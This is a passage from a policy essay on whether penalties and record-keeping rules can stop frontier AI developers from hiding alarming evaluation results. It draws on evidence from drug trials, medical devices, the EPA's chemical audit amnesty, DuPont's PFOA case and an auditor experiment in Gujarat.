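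*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that, before testing a model for chemical and biological risk, developers publicly register an indicative set of results that would suggest it is substantially more dangerous than expected. That would make it harder to explain away an alarming score afterwards.

Some test plans are too sensitive to publish. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for reporting evaluations, suggests publishing a hash of the plan instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing even one word of the document changes the code. The developer can keep the plan secret at first and later show the regulator that it matches the published code.

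A developer can get around registration by running a test privately until the model passes and only then registering it. A regulator could respond by giving no credit for reassuring results from unregistered tests while still requiring developers to report alarming ones. It would also need records of every run, preferably ones that the testing software creates automatically. The penalty for a missing record should be at least as large as the penalty for omitting the worst result it might have contained, so that the developer doesn't gain by deleting it.

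Records also matter in Polinsky and Shavell's model, because a duty to disclose can work only if the state has some chance of finding out what the company knows. They point out that the state, unlike a private auditor, can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. Those powers are much more useful if there are records to find. For the $20 billion developer, record-keeping that raised the chance of punishment from 10% to 20% would double the expected European penalty to $120 million, more than the gain from the omission.

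A direct question can also deter omission. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers to state the number of runs and to confirm whether the report includes the most concerning score obtained under any condition. A developer that left out its worst score would have to admit the omission, refuse to answer or lie outright, and lying is riskier than saying nothing about the score.

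These measures would not cover every experiment, because researchers often discover dangers while looking for something else and cannot register a test for a danger they don't expect. A duty to report may still discourage the curiosity that leads to such discoveries. But developers would run many experiments anyway to improve their products, so the duty should most discourage tests whose only use is to measure danger. Those are also the easiest tests for a regulator to require.

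### Saying less about risk

Penalties for misleading statements could make companies more cautious about what they say in public, since an executive who never mentions catastrophic risk cannot mislead anyone about it. Some critics of SB 53 have made this argument, especially about interviews and blog posts, which the law does not require. Defenders of the law reply that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, and that the law requires large developers to publish reports about risk.

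Economic theory doesn't settle whether penalties for omission should deter. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled companies that investors can sue for withholding bad news. They found that the threat of lawsuits reduced voluntary disclosure of good news, because silence became more reassuring, but concluded that stricter law can still be an efficient way to get information to investors. Janssen and Roy (2019), in *Regulating Product Communication*, found that higher fines for false claims can lead competing companies to disclose too much instead of too little.

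The effect on AI companies probably depends on the setting. A penalty should improve mandatory reports, which must cover risk anyway, but it will discourage some frank remarks in interviews. California's good-faith exception limits that effect by protecting honest and reasonable opinions.

Fear of publicity can also discourage cooperation with outsiders. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to reveal stress tests that expose weak safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to host outside evaluators within the company if less of the outcome becomes public. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it discloses, and wanted to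 reserve the most sensitive details for trusted technical bodies.

Confidential reporting to a regulator would remove much of the fear of publicity without letting developers withhold bad results. A safe harbour needs tighter limits, because if it covered all the consequences of a dangerous model, a developer could report the danger, release the model anyway and escape liability for the harm. It would make more sense to protect the developer only from penalties for its earlier silence, and only if it reported the problem before anyone else discovered it.

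### Not writing dangers down

A company may also run a test but avoid recording what the result means. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that without rules on documentation, developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress written evidence of danger. They quote legal advice from the website FindLaw about a well-meaning engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw. An opposing lawyer could later use the email to persuade a jury.

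Casper and colleagues also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), in which a California appeals court upheld damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The evidence included Ford's own crash tests and its estimates of what safer designs would cost. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million. Ford could have avoided the award by fixing the fuel tank, but a company might instead conclude from the case that it should keep fewer records.

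*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic about documentation. Drawing on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, it argues that transparency lowers the legal exposure of responsible developers. Both arguments can be right, because a record of a warning helps a company that acted on it and hurts one that ignored it. Companies are therefore most tempted to write nothing before they have decided whether to act, which is also when a written warning would be most useful to the people deciding.

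Casper and colleagues would require developers to document their risk assessments and safety measures, and would give regulators the full versions. Courts could then compare developers' records. A company with unusually thin files would stand out, so writing little down would also carry a risk.

They acknowledge the objection that such rules would burden developers, but reply that the leading companies have already promised to do much of this work. A greater difficulty is that a company can comply with a documentation rule by producing long, bland files. A regulator can require a score, a date and the reviewer's name, and check that they are there, but it cannot easily make the reviewer write down that the result frightened them.

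## Whether penalties do deter: evidence from other industries

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether their penalties make developers report bad results. The best evidence comes from drugs, medical devices, chemicals and factory pollution. In those industries, large statutory penalties did little when the regulator could not notice omissions or never punished them. Companies and auditors reported more honestly when someone could check their reports.

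### What drug companies told the FDA and what they published

In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared how the FDA's review files and medical journals reported the same antidepressant trials. A company seeking approval has to report all its trials to the FDA, but at the time it could largely choose what to publish.

The FDA's files held 74 trials of 12 drugs. The agency had judged 38 of them positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the measure chosen in advance, and all but one of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in articles that made them look positive, and three were published as not positive. A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful. Publication rates varied by drug. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant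 trials*, every fluoxetine (Prozac) trial was published, while 60% of the sertraline (Zoloft) trials were not.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. In the table, effect size is the drug's advantage over placebo, measured in standard deviations.

| | Older drugs (approved 1987–2004) | Newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
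|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Trials that were not positive and were published accurately | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The update counts 37 older trials as not positive, one more than the original paper.)

Six of the newer trials were never published, and five of those tested the same drug, vilazodone. Two unsuccessful trials of desvenlafaxine were published only in an article that pooled their results. The article also handled dropouts differently from the original plan, which made the combined result statistically significant. It did report that each trial had failed on its own, but not until the fifth page of the results section.

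The companies had given the FDA the results they kept from doctors, so compulsory submission produced a fuller record than voluntary publication. Turner and colleagues credit the FDA's practice of collecting each trial's plan before the trial starts, which prevents a company from hiding that it took place.

It is much harder to draw conclusions about penalties. The researchers treated the FDA's files as complete, so their comparison would miss any trial that a company hid from both the FDA and the journals. They also did not compare companies that faced different penalties. A company that submits a failed trial may fear prosecution, but it also wants its drug approved and knows that the agency expects the result.

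The improvement among newer drugs also has several possible causes. Medical journals began to require advance registration in 2005, Congress required companies to register trials and post results in 2007, and lawsuits and bad publicity made selective publication less respectable. Turner and colleagues think the new rules mattered a lot but accept that reporting might have improved without them. Their newer sample is small and covers benefits, not safety. When they counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the gap between files and journals disappeared.

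### Duties that regulators rarely enforce

The 2007 law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, normally within a year of completing the trial. If a sponsor ignores a notice, the FDA can fine it for each day it fails to comply. The daily fine was originally $10,000 and has since risen with inflation.

In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials that were legally due to report results by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 41% of the trials on time and for 64% by the date of the check. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. This suggests that poor administration was part of the problem, since companies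 had more to gain from hiding a bad result.

The FDA had fined nobody by then, and it appears to have fined nobody since. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that it could have collected more than $5 billion in fines. Warnings may work better than that record implies. Reshma Ramachandran, Christopher Morten and Joseph Ross reported in *JAMA* in 2021 that most sponsors who received a preliminary letter from the FDA then supplied what was missing, but the agency had sent only a few dozen letters in eight years.

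Still, 64% is high compliance for a duty that nobody enforced. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that in October 2020, nearly 90% of the trials due from those universities had no results on the registry and were under no legal obligation to post any. The comparison is loose, because British researchers had other places to report and most sponsors in DeVito's sample were not British universities. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a legal duty has some effect even without fines, perhaps because large organisations assign someone to comply with it.

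A trial with no results in the registry may have reported them elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017, not all of them covered by the law. 46% had results in the registry, but 81% had reported results somewhere within five years.

Companies are more punctual with reports of injuries. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined about 1.6 million reports that drug companies had to send the FDA within 15 days. About 10% were late, including some 40,000 that involved a death. Reports of deaths were slightly more likely to be late than others, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences. A well-run system would produce the reverse, though deaths may take longer to investigate.

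Makers of medical devices normally have 30 days to report an adverse event to the US Food and Drug Administration. *Late Adverse Event Reporting from Medical Device Manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., *BMJ*, 2025) examined more than 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022 and found that 71% arrived on time and about 14% arrived late, most of those by more than six months. The remaining 15% or so had missing or invalid dates, so it is unknown whether they were late. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which should make enforcement easier because a regulator could start with them.

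Both studies measure only how late reports were. They rely on the date the manufacturer says it learned of the event, and the data exclude events that manufacturers never reported. A report filed on time can also be misleading. *Why are there deadly drugs?* describes incidents in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

Public attention seems to speed up reports of drug reactions. For the antibiotic telithromycin, the median time between a patient's reaction and a report to the FDA fell from 327.5 days to 16 after the agency issued an advisory, according to *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*. However, doctors and patients cause much of that delay, so the drop is weak evidence about companies' honesty.

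When the government punishes drug companies, the fines can be large. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified*, a study of cases from 1997 to 2019, reports $1.7 billion in criminal fines on three manufacturers, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs. It concludes that in most of the cases, the manufacturer hid evidence of harm or the FDA overlooked it. The researchers chose drugs already known to have caused serious harm, so they could not count companies that reported a danger promptly for fear of such a fine.

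### The chemical audit programme

The closest thing to a direct test of whether penalties deter companies from hiding results comes from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The maximum penalty in 1991 was $25,000 for each day of delay.

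The EPA had found that some companies were explaining away bad results. When a chemical caused tumours in animals, for instance, they weighed the finding against other evidence and decided it did not need reporting. The agency thought companies should report such findings first and argue about them afterwards. Companies complained that the EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that the huge penalties discouraged them from searching their old files.

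The EPA denied changing the law's meaning but tried to meet the second complaint. *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) set out its offer. A company that searched its files and handed over what it should have reported would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to $1 million in total. The company had to accept that every late study was a violation, and a senior official had to certify that the final report was complete. The EPA warned that it would actively pursue companies that stayed out, and it kept the right to punish participants for anything they wrongly held back.

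The programme reduced the penalty for an animal study submitted one year late from a theoretical figure of about $9.1 million to $6,000. It also capped each company's total penalty at $1 million, so a company with 167 unreported animal studies could disclose another hundred without paying more.

About 120 companies signed up. Wagner (2004) reports in *Commons Ignorance* that companies volunteered 11,000 studies, four times as many as the EPA had received in the previous 15 years. That implies about 2,750 earlier submissions, or some 180 a year. If all 11,000 should have been reported earlier, companies had been submitting only about one in five reportable studies.

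That figure is probably too pessimistic. Lawyers would have told companies to submit doubtful studies while the penalty was low, especially once they had reached the cap. But the count leaves out companies that did not join and studies that participants still withheld. Even if only half of the 11,000 were reportable, companies had withheld twice as many studies as they had submitted. The total is also large compared with all substantial-risk submissions since 1977, which *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), a history by former EPA managers and other specialists, puts at a little over 20,000.

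A penalty of $25,000 a day had not made companies comply, probably because the expected penalty for silence was close to zero. The EPA had little chance of discovering a study in a company's files, while a company that confessed late exposed itself to the full amount. The programme made the penalty for confessing small and silence somewhat riskier. We cannot tell how much of the response came from the discount and how much from the threat, since every company received both.

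An amnesty is also hard to repeat, because companies that expect another one have a reason to wait. The EPA said it would make this offer only once, though it went on using milder versions. Under a general policy published in 1995, the EPA cut the main part of a penalty by 75% for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations, but excluded repeated violations and those that caused actual harm.

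In a later initiative on nitrates, nearly 600 companies audited more than 1,000 sites and paid a total of about $1.4 million, or roughly $2,400 each. EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results* states that the share of nitrate releases reported rose from 60% to 98%. EPA was assessing its own initiative and had no comparison group, but an increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the missing reports covered routine releases, which are less embarrassing for a company than a study linking its product to cancer.

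### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont took part in the audit programme but withheld one of its most important findings. The company used PFOA, a synthetic chemical that stays in the body for years, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it learned from blood tests that the chemical had passed from pregnant workers to their babies. From 1987 it also knew that tap water near the plant contained more PFOA than DuPont's own safety guideline allowed. It did not report either fact to the EPA.

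DuPont could have disclosed the 1981 tests cheaply under the programme, but it settled its case there in 1996 without doing so. The next year the EPA asked the company for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under a waste permit. DuPont sent some information but left out the tests. The request had little force while the EPA had no means of checking the answer, although a direct question should make omission riskier, as the last section argued.

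The EPA found out in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for people who lived near the plant. He had obtained DuPont's documents in a class action over their drinking water and sent copies to the agency. In 2004 he sent it blood test results for 12 residents, which DuPont had not submitted.

EPA staff explained in a memorandum how much they might have won in court for the 1981 tests alone.

| Outcome in court | Maximum penalty |
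|---|---|
| Full daily rate for nearly 20 years | $183.8 million |
| Full daily rate, but only for the five years before the complaint | $16.6 million |
| Reduced rate, because the omission had not directly disrupted the EPA's work | $6.1 million |

DuPont could also have argued that the claim was too old to bring. In December 2005 it settled eight alleged violations by agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. A spokesperson said the company had read the reporting rules differently from the EPA, and it admitted no liability, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). The penalty was the largest the EPA had ever obtained without going to court. It came to about $520,000 for each year of DuPont's silence.

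The EPA's earlier leniency made its case against DuPont harder to win. The agency had changed the terms of the audit programme several times, and DuPont argued that the EPA had waived its claim over the drinking water. The judge wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. A regulator that offers an amnesty therefore needs to state exactly which omissions it forgives and when the offer ends.

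The EPA believed its case against DuPont was a deterrent. In a memorandum written to defend the settlement, it reported a "significant increase" in risk information from industry after it filed its first complaint in July 2004, but it gave no numbers. DuPont paid another $3.3 million in 2010 for 57 violations of the same reporting duty, an average of about $58,000 each (Reliable Plant carried the announcement). Some of those violations may have happened before the 2005 settlement, so the second case does not prove that the first penalty failed.

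Companies seem to report more than they once did. The EPA posted 481 substantial-risk reports in 2017 and 569 in 2018, compared with about 180 submissions a year before the audit programme. The counts may not be strictly comparable, and penalties are only one possible cause of the increase. The Intercept (2021) found that the agency had posted only one report since January 2019, although companies had kept sending them, and had withheld information about more than 1,200 chemicals. This matters for deterrence because an outsider exposed DuPont, and outsiders cannot notice that a study is missing if they cannot see what companies have submitted.

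### Paying auditors to tell the truth in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a change in who checks the evidence. Gujarat's factories with high pollution potential must send the state regulator an annual audit, including readings of their emissions. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Dishonest auditors could already lose their licence under the rules. Yet a factory could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were presumably making the numbers up.

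Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories over two years. For those factories:

- the regulator's scheme assigned the auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements;
- an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning;
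- in the second year, auditors who reported more accurately earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading below the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The result held when the researchers compared each auditor's work under the two systems, so the same people behaved differently depending on who paid them.

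The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The fall was concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely when it had evidence. The expected-penalty calculation would predict this fall, because better information had made fines more likely even though no one had raised them.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the result may not carry over to other industries or countries. It is still a reason to worry about AI audits in which the developer selects and pays the auditor, because an auditor who reports that three evaluations are missing risks losing the next contract.

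### What the wider research finds

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed about a hundred studies of attempts to deter corporate crime and found no consistent effect from punishment alone. Inspections looked more promising, particularly where inspectors also explained how to comply. Combining several measures, such as inspections, advice and penalties, produced the best results.

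The review does not prove that penalties fail. Many of the studies it covered were weak, and few were experiments. Most relied on official records, which can make a policy that deters crime appear to increase it, because a regulator that searches harder finds more violations. The studies also covered pollution, workplace safety and fraud in general, and few looked separately at the omission of facts from a submission.

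Newer work suggests that a penalty deters more when other companies hear about it. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about fines above a set amount, usually $40,000. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared cases with fines just above and just below that amount. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

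More checking does not always help. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan later reported, in 2018, that roughly doubling inspections in Gujarat barely reduced pollution. The regulator already targeted the factories it suspected most, so the extra visits, which were assigned at random, mostly turned up minor problems that it did not punish. An AI regulator with a small staff would likewise do better to follow up on anomalies, such as a gap in the numbering of a developer's evaluations, than to inspect every developer equally often.

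### Why the evidence may not transfer to AI

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so nobody will be able to run a study of them comparable to DeVito's, which covered thousands of trials, or the Gujarat experiment, which divided 473 factories into two groups. With so few companies, one company's change of policy could hide any effect of the law. The small number also has an advantage, because a regulator can get to know each developer and all of them will hear about a serious penalty against one, as Cruise's competitors would have heard about the loss of its permits.

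AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a model may no longer be on sale by the time a regulator has investigated an omission. DuPont, by contrast, paid its penalty 24 years after the blood tests. Managers who expect to have moved on will give little weight to a distant fine. Even the one-year deadline for trial results would be too slow for AI. Fast releases also make omissions more valuable to the developer, because avoiding a month's delay is worth more when the product will lead the market for only three or four months.

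The inspectors in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant, and an auditor whose reading was far below theirs had to explain the difference. AI models have no standard test for dangerous capabilities, so two competent teams can test one model for the same capability and get different scores if they use different prompts, tools or amounts of computing power. A developer accused of a false report can blame the method, and it may be right. Repeat checks would work better if developers had to keep the exact model version, test questions and settings, so that a regulator could rerun the original evaluation.

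Harms from AI models can be harder to count than harms in other industries. Researchers could measure late injury reports because each report concerned a particular patient and carried two dates, and laboratories could find PFOA in blood decades later. If an AI model gives somebody useful help with a weapon or a fraud, there may be no victim yet, and the victim of a later crime may never learn that a model was involved. The best record is often the developer's own logs, which the developer can delete. For the largest risks, no disaster has happened yet, so counting disasters can't show whether developers are reporting alarming results or hiding them.
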